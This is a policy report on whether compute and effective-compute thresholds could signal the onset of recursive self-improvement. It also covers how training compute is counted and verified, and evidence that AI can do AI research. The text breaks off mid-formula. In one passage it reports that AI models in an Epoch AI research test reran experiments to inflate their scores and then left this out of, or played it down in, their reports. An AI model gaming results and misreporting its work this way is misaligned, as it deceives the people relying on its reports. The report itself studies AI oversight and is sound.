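# Compute and effective-compute thresholds as signs that recursive self-improvement has begun

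## What compute thresholds measure and what recursive self-improvement is

A compute threshold is a fixed amount of computing power above which a rule applies. Lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have written such thresholds into rules for artificial intelligence (AI), mainly to identify models that need closer scrutiny. Some proposals go further and would pause AI development once a developer passed a threshold. The pause would be a response to recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do that research better. People who draft such proposals favor computing power as a measure because outsiders can count and verify it, while the pace of research inside a company is much harder to observe.

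### Counting compute

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one addition or one multiplication. Training a model means repeatedly showing it data and adjusting its parameters, the numerical values that determine its output. The similar-looking unit FLOP/s measures how many operations a chip performs per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled, which would make FLOP/s the car's speed.

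*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the scale with Nvidia's A100, a chip that many developers have used for training. One A100 can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

Developers can estimate the total before they start. For a dense transformer, the kind of language model in which every parameter helps to process every piece of text, a short formula comes close:

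C ≈ 6ND

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the words and word fragments that make up the training text. The six comes from the arithmetic of a single token. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, which is two operations. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards costs about four more. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

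6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

A single A100 at full rated speed would need about 190,000 weeks to do this much computation, so developers run thousands of chips in parallel. The total is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and below the 10^26 that American rules have used. Training compute scales with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, so increasing both by two-thirds would be enough to reach the American threshold. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that rate, the tenfold gap between the two thresholds amounts to about twenty months of growth.

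Heim and Koessler favor counting compute as much for its convenience as for its accuracy. A developer knows the figure early, cannot reduce it without making the model worse (as long as the methods stay the same), and can have a cloud provider confirm it without revealing the model's design. Compute is less useful as a guide to risk, because the two are linked only through a series of imperfect correlations. More training compute tends to lower a model's loss, the measure of error in its predictions; lower loss tends to go with greater capability; and greater capability tends to go with greater risk. Heim and Koessler conclude that compute is a very crude proxy for risk. Using it as a sign of self-improvement requires further links, from general capability to skill at AI research, and from that skill to faster research.

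### Filter, cap and trigger

How much this crudeness matters depends on what the threshold is used for. It can be a filter that selects models for scrutiny, so that the developer of a model above the threshold has to notify a regulator, test the model and report the results, but may carry on. It can be a cap, which forbids only the training runs above the threshold. It can also trigger a pause. In that case, a run above the threshold is treated as evidence about the state of the whole field, so the pause also stops work that may be well below the threshold, possibly at companies that never came near it.

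Heim and Koessler defend using compute thresholds as a filter by pointing to similar screening rules elsewhere. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, for example, an online platform must assess its systemic risks once it has 45 million monthly users in the EU. Reaching that number doesn't in itself make a platform dangerous, but the rule is tolerable because it only triggers an assessment. They conclude that the cruder a measure is, the less burdensome and final the requirement attached to it should be.

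A pause fits poorly with that principle. If a filter catches a harmless model, its developer loses some time and money on tests. A pause triggered without good reason halts valuable work across an industry, and one triggered late comes after the acceleration has begun. Heim and Koessler do accept precautionary measures based on compute, provided that regulators can lift them once they prove unnecessary. That exception might allow a short pause with a clear way to end it, but it would not allow an open-ended one. In its essay *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, similarly argues that the terms of any credible pause must settle what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

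### The thresholds now in law

The European and Californian thresholds in force in late 2026 are both filters. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is as capable as the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the presumption is wrong in its case. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute on other grounds, and it must adjust the threshold when changes in technology require it. These rules have applied since August 2025. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, enforcement began on 2 August 2026, and the amendments EU lawmakers adopted that year postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems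 but not this enforcement.

The American threshold began with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and which required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it on taking office. California still uses the same figure. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department must recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to change the definition, and must favour definitions that someone other than the developer can verify. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier-AI laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's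 *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September on a draft federal law that would override state AI laws.

Lawmakers wrote none of these thresholds to detect self-improvement. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage from a single incident in which a model helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or evades its developer's control. The European list of risks, as given in Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), covers cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights. SB 53 comes closest to addressing self-improvement in requiring large developers to assess the risks of using their own models internally, where AI-driven research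 would happen. But that assessment is for catastrophic harm, and developers need not report how fast their research is going.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Office covered the automation of AI research and development in a stocktaking it presented on 16 November 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing California's SB 53, names recursive self-improvement among the challenges to which the state has yet to respond.

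### Recursive self-improvement and its onset

Definitions of recursive self-improvement tend to describe its completed form. Anthropic uses the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. In its essay, which uses figures up to May 2026, Anthropic judged that it had not reached that point. Ziosi and colleagues define recursive self-improvement as the full automation of AI research and development, which they think could cause an "intelligence explosion", or runaway growth in AI capability.

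Parts of the loop appear much earlier than the whole. In Anthropic's account of its own work, people wrote all the code until 2023, then began pasting in short snippets from chatbots. Agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) later wrote whole files, and by 2026 they were running code and handing hours of work to other agents. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code the company merged before February 2025, and more than 80% in May 2026. People still chose most of the problems and decided which results to trust. It would be hard to identify one month in this history as the start of recursive self-improvement.

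The company separates two futures that a pause would have to tell apart. In one, AI does most of the work and efficiency gains compound, but people continue to set the direction and judge the results. In the other, the loop closes and people move to the edges, where they oversee and check. What keeps the first from running as fast as the second is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering: the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. Suppose AI takes over a share p of research work and does it s times faster than people did, while people do the rest at their old speed. If the steps follow one another, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

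1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Let s be 10. Research then runs at twice its old speed when AI does about 56% of the work, five times when AI does about 89%, and ten times only at 100%, when the loop has closed. Speed rises smoothly throughout, so no point on the curve marks the start of self-improvement. An observer who dates self-improvement from a doubling of research speed will announce it long before one who waits for the last human step to disappear, even though both read the same data correctly. These numbers are only illustrative, and the formula ignores the time experiments take to run, which does not shrink just because an AI system designed them.

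This report therefore defines the onset of recursive self-improvement as the point at which AI's own contribution makes AI progress markedly faster than it would otherwise be. Applying this definition requires estimating how fast progress would have been without the AI, which nobody can observe, and putting a number on "markedly", for which there is no generally agreed figure. Jackson's *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US policy group, discusses how to distinguish routine AI development from recursive self-improvement. The institute's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* reports broad agreement that recursively self-improving systems need a new kind of oversight, but no consensus on its form.

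Reserving the term "recursive self-improvement" for the closed loop would avoid the vagueness, because the closed loop is at least a definite event. A sceptic would add that if research is driven mainly by choosing the right problems, a machine that only carries out other people's ideas is little more than a good assistant, however much of the code it writes. Anthropic replies that paradigm-shifting ideas are years apart and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, which AI already does well. If so, research could accelerate a great deal while people still choose every problem. This matters more for a pause than the terminology does, because a trigger that waits for full autonomy would go off only after most of the speed-up in the example above had already happened, when few people were left in the process to notice that something had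 gone wrong. An earlier trigger would allow more time, but somebody would have to judge where to set it.

### Proxy and direct triggers

A car owner faces a similar choice over engine oil. She can change it every 10,000 kilometres, or she can have a garage test it and change it once it has broken down. Distance is only correlated with wear. Short winter trips ruin the oil sooner, and if she switches to a better oil, the 10,000-kilometre rule becomes too cautious. The test measures wear directly, but she has to trust the mechanic unless she can run it herself, whereas anyone can read the odometer.

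The mileage rule is a proxy trigger because it depends on a quantity that is easier to observe than the event of concern and only correlated with it. The oil test is a direct trigger because it depends on a measure of the event itself. In AI, a proxy trigger might start a pause when any training run passed a given number of FLOP, while a direct trigger might start one when AI had sped up AI research by a stated factor. An outside party could, at least in principle, verify that a run had passed the FLOP threshold without trusting the developer's word. Verifying the research speed-up would rely on records, staff surveys and judgements from inside the company being checked. Some designs fall between the two, such as thresholds in "effective compute", which adjust the FLOP count for better algorithms, and schemes in which passing a compute threshold only prompts a closer test.

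There is some reason to expect compute to be informative about recursive self-improvement. Anthropic expects that once AI systems build their own successors, the pace of progress will depend on how much compute they have, or on how quickly they find ways to use it more efficiently. That includes the compute they use to run experiments and copies of themselves as researchers, whereas legal thresholds count only the operations used to train one model. That count is easy to check, but it is unclear what it can show about how much of the research AI is doing and how much faster the research goes as a result.

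## How training compute is counted and verified, and what the count leaves out

Training compute is easier to check than the other inputs to AI because a large training run leaves physical traces. A frontier run occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks, and the chips need buildings, cooling and a great deal of electricity. Data and code are easy to copy and hard to track, and a research idea may never leave the company where it originated. The chips also come from very few suppliers, so a regulator who wants to know where they went has few companies to ask. According to *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that fewer than two dozen factories made advanced chips in 2023.

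Developers also know the figure early, since they have to reserve chips in advance. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer should estimate the total before starting the large pre-training run, the first stage in which a model learns to predict text. If the estimate falls below the threshold, the developer should keep tracking the compute it actually uses. Knowing the figure early is an advantage for a pause, because a compute trigger could go off before the model exists, whereas a capability trigger has to wait until somebody has trained it.

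### Estimating compute from hardware

The formula C ≈ 6ND starts from the design of the model. A second method starts from the machines:

C = N × H × U × L

Here N is the number of chips (earlier it was the number of parameters), H is the peak speed of each chip in FLOP/s, and L is the length of the run in seconds. U is utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. It is well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

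Take 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, which is about the speed of Nvidia's H100. If they run at 40% utilisation for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, they perform

10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is three times the EU's threshold, which this cluster would pass after about 29 days. A cluster of 100,000 such chips would pass the American figure of 10^26 in the same time. A regulator who received reports once a quarter could learn of either crossing two months late.

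Because the two methods rest on different evidence, an auditor can use one to check the other. Suppose a developer declares the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That run would keep the 10,000 chips busy for about 104 days. If the site's electricity records show 200 days at full load, the developer would need to explain what the chips were doing for the other 96 or so days.

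Outsiders can learn the number and type of chips from purchase records and roughly estimate the length of a run from power use. Utilisation is harder to observe, but they can calculate a ceiling on compute without it, because no chip exceeds its peak speed. For example, 10,000 of these chips would need at least about 116 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. It is therefore easier to show that a small site has not passed a threshold than to show how close a large one has come.

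The estimates are also approximate. The European Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%, so a developer could in good faith report a true total of 1.15 × 10^25 FLOP as 0.9 × 10^25, which is below the 10^25 threshold. That margin is acceptable when the threshold only selects models for closer review, but if crossing it triggered a pause, every developer slightly below it would have a strong incentive to choose assumptions that kept its estimate there.

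### Verifying a declared figure

Regulators currently rely largely on developers' own figures for training compute. Ansari compared arrangements in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom in April 2026 and found that none had an independent technical way to confirm that a declared figure was accurate or that a developer had declared all its relevant runs.

Since August, the European Commission has had the legal power to evaluate AI models before release, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that carries out evaluations had 36 staff, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the EU's AI Office has so far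 relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers where those fall short.

The most readily available evidence is the records that cloud companies already keep for billing: which chips a customer used, for how many hours, how the chips were connected and how much power they drew. In research that Ansari cites, software classifiers identified AI training from such signals with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model in cooperative settings. Nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against an operator who does not want to be identified. Each cloud company's records cover only its own customers, and no outside supplier keeps records on a developer that owns its data centres. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a stronger proposal, in which developers would give notice of large runs and cloud companies would check for that notice before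 providing the chips.

A chip registry would record each advanced chip from manufacture to destruction, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. Ansari considers registries feasible in the near term, with existing customs data as a partial substitute. A regulator with a complete registry would know how many chips a company has and how fast they are. The regulator could then calculate the ceiling described above, but would not know what the chips had computed.

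Site inspection needs no new technology. Inspectors can count machines, read power meters and compare both with the developer's account, and nuclear treaties provide a long precedent. However, the international agreements that might send inspectors to AI data centres are still proposals or in early talks. Inspection is also labour-intensive and only samples what happens at a site. Power meters run continuously, but their readings alone cannot show whether a site is training AI or doing other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise false alarms.

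With on-chip mechanisms, the hardware itself would produce the evidence. The H100 already has counters that record its operations, but Nvidia built them to find faults, not to withstand tampering. In a more secure design, a separate processor in a sealed enclosure would monitor everything entering and leaving the AI chip and keep a signed tally. Researchers have also proposed "proof of training", in which the developer saves copies of the model at intervals and an inspector later repeats a few stretches of the training to check whether they lead from one copy to the next. Ansari classes both approaches as needing further research. He cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need between 18 months and four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough. If work began at the end of 2026, they would be widespread enough between about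 2032 and 2034. Expert opinion in the UN brief on whether this is possible between rival states ranges from production at scale in two years, for tens of millions of dollars, to total impossibility.

Ansari argues that governance hardware need not be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence. That is a reasonable standard for a declared run, where an inspector knows which site to visit and which figure to test. The EU Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* also discusses the separate problem of undeclared runs. To rule them out, an inspector has to account for all the capacity that could have hosted one. Ruling them out matters more for a pause than for the laws now in force, because under a pause a developer that declared a large run would have to halt its own work.

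### What goes into the count

Before anyone can verify a total, someone has to decide which operations to count, and modern training has many parts. Developers train models partly on synthetic data, which is text written by other models. After pre-training, they refine models with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. They often train a second model, called a reward model, to do the scoring. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". Developers also abandon some runs and start others from an existing model.

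The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training, which the European Commission interprets as all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 synthetic samples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. The Commission also lists exceptions, several of them large. Its guidelines are not legally binding, but it uses them to enforce the law. No technical standard exists to replace them, and according to the European Parliament, the Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models by October 2026.

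*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes a wider count. Its first principle is to include all the compute a developer uses on a project, whether or not it went into the final model. The table compares the two approaches.

| Use of compute | Does it count under the EU guidelines? | Does it count under the proposed principles? |
|---|---|---|
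| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data | Yes, including discarded samples, unless the data is publicly accessible | Yes, unless the data is an open resource from someone else |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | No | Yes, unless the teacher is an open model from someone else |
| Training a reward model | No | Yes |
| Failed experiments and discarded versions | No, if they contribute only lessons for people | Yes |
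| Repeating calculations to save memory | No | Yes |
| Safety testing | No | No, if it serves only to reduce risks to society |
| Exploratory research | No, if it contributes only lessons for people | Unclear; the developer has to justify its choice |

The argument for the wider count is that developers will move compute into whatever category is exempt. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developers reported direct costs of less than $6 million, leaving out the cost of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model from which V3 was distilled. Casper and colleagues similarly criticize the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose guidelines would count only the end-to-end training of the final model and exclude discarded branches.

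They exempt open resources that a developer gets free from others, because the compute used to make them may be unknown. To stop developers from publishing a half-finished model and then building on it without counting its compute, they suggest that regulators might still count anything the same developer released in the previous six months or so. They would also set a separate threshold for cost, since human-written data is expensive but takes no compute, while machine-written data is cheap but takes compute. Developers would have to file itemised reports, with reasons for each exemption, that an auditor could check.

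The exception for failed experiments and exploratory research is the most relevant to recursive self-improvement. The Commission leaves out compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as a project that discovers a more efficient way to train. That is sensible for a rule about individual models, because the lessons may benefit every model the company makes afterwards. But a company could then greatly increase the compute it uses for research without changing the official total for any model. Because the exception refers to lessons learnt by humans, it is unclear whether it still applies when an AI system designs the experiment, reads the result and changes the next training run.

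The Commission treats the original developer's later work on a model as part of the same model, so its fine-tuning adds to the running total. Another company that modifies the model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, that cutoff is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the company cannot find or estimate the original figure, and the model is already above the EU's threshold, the cutoff is a third of that threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission chose a relative rule because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute on a larger model. It expects few modifications to reach the cutoff at present. However, much smaller additions of compute can change what a model can do, as the next examples show.

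It is also unclear whether the Act covers models that stay inside a company, which may well include an AI system that does AI research. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. But the Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include using it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model they never release falls outside the law. A rule meant to catch self-improvement would have to specify whether it covers internal models.

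### Capability from outside the count

When EU legislators drafted the AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99% of training compute, and more pre-training reliably produced a more capable model. In a 2025 article, writers from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, and from Google DeepMind described how the link between training compute and capability had weakened. One reason was reasoning training, a form of post-training that teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering. It is included in the compute count, but it appeared to improve models far more per operation than further pre-training would have.

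Their main example compares two OpenAI models. GPT-4o answered 48% of questions correctly on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and 50% on a set of hard mathematics problems. After reasoning training and with more computing time per question, o1 reached 77% and 95%. The writers guess that o1 was built on GPT-4o and that the reasoning training took less than a tenth of the compute used for pre-training, though OpenAI had published neither fact. If similar gains held for a model pre-trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenth more compute would improve it a great deal but bring the total only to 9.9 × 10^24, still below the European threshold of 10^25.

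Returns like these may not last. Epoch AI and its co-authors reported that compute for reasoning training had been growing about tenfold every three to five months. If it started at a tenth of pre-training compute, it would catch up within three to five months, and after that it could grow only as fast as developers added chips or took them from other work. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, Ord (2025) cites the company xAI, which spent about as much compute on reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model as on pre-training, some 10^26 FLOP, apparently without a large gain in performance. The mismatch between compute and capability therefore seems to be worst when reasoning training is new and uses too little compute to show up in the count.

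Distillation raises a model's capability using compute that the EU's count excludes. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the teacher's training compute. At that ratio, a student trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP could keep most of the ability of a teacher trained with 10^26. DistilBERT is a small, older model, so the ratio may not hold for current ones, but the Epoch AI article describes distillation as increasingly standard at leading companies. The EU's count also excludes reward models, although how well they score outputs largely determines what reinforcement learning can achieve.

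How much distillation weakens a compute threshold depends on what the threshold is used for. If it is used to identify every risky model, it will miss a student model whose training compute falls below it. If it is used to trigger a pause, only one run anywhere in the field has to cross it, and the teacher's run would already have done so, provided that its developer declared it. Distillation would matter more once a pause was in force, because developers could keep producing capable small models from teachers they already had.

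Inference scaling is harder to deal with because it can improve performance without any training run crossing the threshold. Inference compute is the compute used to run a finished model, and models often do better when they use more of it on a problem, by reasoning for longer or trying many solutions. Ord cites an estimate that increasing inference compute tenfold on a task improves performance as much as increasing pre-training compute threefold to tenfold. In his example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might match one trained with 10^27 if it used 10,000 times more inference compute.

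Suppose a model trained with 10^24 FLOP is given 10,000 times as much inference compute, which is four successive tenfold increases. If each is worth a threefold increase in pre-training compute, together they are worth about 80-fold, and the model performs like one trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, just below the American threshold of 10^26. If each is worth tenfold, it performs like one trained with 10^28 FLOP. The same model, with the same declared training compute, could thus fall on either side of the threshold depending on how well inference scaling works for the task. Gains also tend to level off after inference compute has grown a few hundred or thousand times, although OpenAI's o3 could use 10,000 times as much as the company's smallest reasoning model.

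The supply of chips also limits the gains from inference scaling. A company that uses 100 times more compute on each task can run only a hundredth as many copies of the model on the same chips. This would make it much harder to sell the model to millions of customers, but would matter less if the company used it on a few important problems. Inference scaling helps most where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and much of AI research is programming. A company could therefore give its own research agents far more compute per task than any customer would pay for, and none of it would appear in the training total.

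Tools add capability with no extra training compute. Epoch AI and its co-authors point to Claude Code, software that gives Anthropic's Claude model access to files, databases and other programs, and makes it a much better coding assistant. They also show that o3 performs significantly better with tools. So two companies with the same model could get very different amounts of research out of it.

Some of these methods can be combined in a repeating cycle. Ord describes iterated distillation and amplification, in which developers let a model think for longer to get better answers, train a new model to produce answers of that quality without the extra thinking, and repeat. DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero learned this way. It began with random moves, used search to choose better ones, and learned to predict the search's choices. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo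 that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version by 100 games to none. Its rating levelled off at 5,185 after 40 days, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Even without search, it played at a professional level.

Ord thinks the same loop in a language model would arguably be a form of recursive self-improvement. It might also stall early, and as of October 2025 he knew of no company that had made it work for language models. Progress is easier to score in Go, where each game has a definite winner, than in most research. The extra inference would, on his reading of the AI Act, count as training compute and push the total above the threshold. The Commission's list makes this less certain because it includes the compute that generates training data but excludes the compute used to train a parent model in distillation. If each generation counted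 as a new model, its official total could therefore leave out the compute used to train all earlier generations.

### Widening the count

Legislators could count more of this compute. They could include teacher models and reward models, as Casper and colleagues propose, or give reasoning training more weight than pre-training. Ord suggests a two-part threshold that would cover any model with more than 10^26 FLOP of pre-training, and any model above a lower figure, such as 10^24, whose post-training prepares it for heavy inference. He concedes that this would be more complicated and would blur the clear line that makes thresholds useful.

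Assigning weights would be difficult. Epoch AI and its co-authors say that researchers have a poor understanding of how much each use of compute adds to capability, and an even poorer one of how the uses interact. For instance, the benefit of reasoning training may depend on the strength of the pre-trained model and the quality of the reward model. A weighted total would therefore rely on someone's estimate of how well each method works, and a developer could dispute that estimate whenever a model was close to the threshold.

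Widening the count to include teacher models and synthetic data also makes it harder to check. A single pre-training run keeps a large block of connected chips busy for weeks, and an auditor can compare the developer's figure with chip-hours and electricity use. But a company may have trained the teacher model a year earlier and may have generated the synthetic data on the same chips that serve its customers. Chip-hours and electricity use can show that those chips were busy, but not whether they were serving customers or generating training data. To find out, the auditor needs the company's job records and a way to check that the jobs are labeled correctly. Proposals to audit how companies divide their compute face part of the same problem.

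Checking is simpler if a regulator ignores what the compute was used for and estimates the total operations a company's chips could have performed from their number, speed and hours of operation. But 100,000 chips at 40% utilisation perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations a year whether they train models, run experiments or answer users' questions, so a threshold on that total would mostly identify large companies. It could cap how much compute a company had, but it would be little help in detecting whether the company had begun to use that compute in a new way.

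A rough ranking by training compute alone may still be enough to decide which models deserve a closer look. Epoch AI and its co-authors expect the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing first among the developers that use the most compute, and those developers can also apply post-training, tools and extra inference to their largest models. A pause trigger depends much more on the exact threshold, and thresholds go out of date. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP within months and that the Commission had not committed to raising it. If that figure had been the pause trigger, ordinary commercial training would have set it off many times over, whether or not AI was doing any of the research.

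## How compute relates to the speed of AI research

A training run can pass a compute threshold without AI doing any research. A pause trigger based on training compute relies on four assumptions: a larger run produces a more capable model, the model can do AI research, its developer delegates research to it, and the delegated work speeds up progress. The evidence for the first assumption is fairly strong, but it gets weaker with each later one. Whether the last holds depends heavily on whether labour or compute is the scarcer input to research.

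### From a larger run to a model that can do research

Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) compares these scores with training compute and finds that they rise by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. Plotted against that logarithm, scores have stayed close to a straight line over many orders of magnitude of compute. A tenfold increase in compute therefore goes with a gain of about 6.5 × ln(10) ≈ 15 points. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025.

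The index measures general capability, which is only a rough guide to research skill. Cunningham and colleagues separate the "narrow" capabilities that help improve algorithms from the "broad" ones that matter to the rest of the economy, and one kind can rise without the other. High scores also don't guarantee good work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its index.

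Whether models can do AI research depends on the kind of research. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report results from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Public models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. The best models now succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, and that length doubles about every 3.6 months. However, these tasks have answers that are easy to check, and much research does not. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents worked on unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

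*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of the whole research process, from having an idea to analysing the results. Epoch AI chose a recent paper by human researchers that introduced a training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. It then asked two models that had never seen that paper, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a technique that would beat the same strong baseline. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour) and no internet access.

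On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain. But Sol's method made training much slower, and part of its score came from repeated runs that Epoch AI had not meant to allow. After correcting for both, Epoch AI put the figure at 15%, and even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. In the full report, Owen (2026) puts Fable 5's gain at 2%, which Owen and Bye count as no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate their results, but Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing and Sol left them out.

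Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably memorised the human paper, but they also fell short of its results. Astra did best by partly rebuilding the published technique, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several failed experiments. This suggests that implementing ideas was a bottleneck, as well as coming up with them. The study covers a single technique, and Owen and Bye describe progress as exceptionally fast, so the percentages may soon be out of date. The study still shows that a leading developer's best public model, with thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, could fail at a complete research project in 2026.

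Tests on narrower problems are easier to repeat. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports 153 unsupervised attempts by 18 models to speed up the training of a small language model, each using eight H200 chips for up to eight days. Prime Intellect is not confident that methods found this way would work at larger scales. Developers also run such tests before releasing a model. OpenAI judged in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that none of the GPT-5.6 models reached its own "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

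### From delegation to faster progress

A developer may have a model that can do research and still leave most of the research to people. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that it is unclear how far benchmark results carry over into productivity, because fitting AI into real work causes friction. In addition, most benchmarks test software engineering, which doesn't include choosing research ideas.

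The best evidence of delegation to AI comes from the companies themselves. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, so the share must have started at 1% or less. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's researchers use GPT-5.6 Sol throughout development, from debugging training systems to running experiments, and that token output per researcher more than doubled with GPT-5.6.

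Chan and colleagues propose other ways to track delegation, including how researchers spend their time, how a company divides its compute, and how much of its research budget goes to compute instead of wages. Outsiders can estimate some of these from public sources, but the more revealing figures are in company records. Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and used its own judgement to rate how far current AI automates each one, on a scale from 0 to 5.

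Delegating work to AI also has to speed up progress. Cunningham and colleagues collect several estimates of AI's effect on productivity. Technical workers in a METR survey reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's staff reported a roughly fourfold gain with Claude Mythos Preview. The code merged per Anthropic engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. However, these figures mostly describe the work that goes into research, and experiments may still take as long as before.

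Analysts can also measure research by its output, checking whether models' capabilities are improving faster than before. METR (2026) cautions that this evidence arrives late, because gains appear only after someone has trained a model that has them. Analysts also have to separate AI's contribution from those of human researchers and extra training compute, as Anthropic tried to do for Mythos Preview. In a note on the economics paper, METR staff call the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in the loop.

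### Labour and compute as inputs to research

AI research needs cognitive labour, which can come from people or AI systems, and compute for experiments. More labour can partly make up for a lack of compute. Researchers with more time can design experiments more carefully, drop weak ideas before testing them, or learn from small runs what would otherwise take a large one. But they eventually have to test their ideas, and some tests need many chips.

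Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, represent this trade-off with a standard formula from economics, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution production function:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

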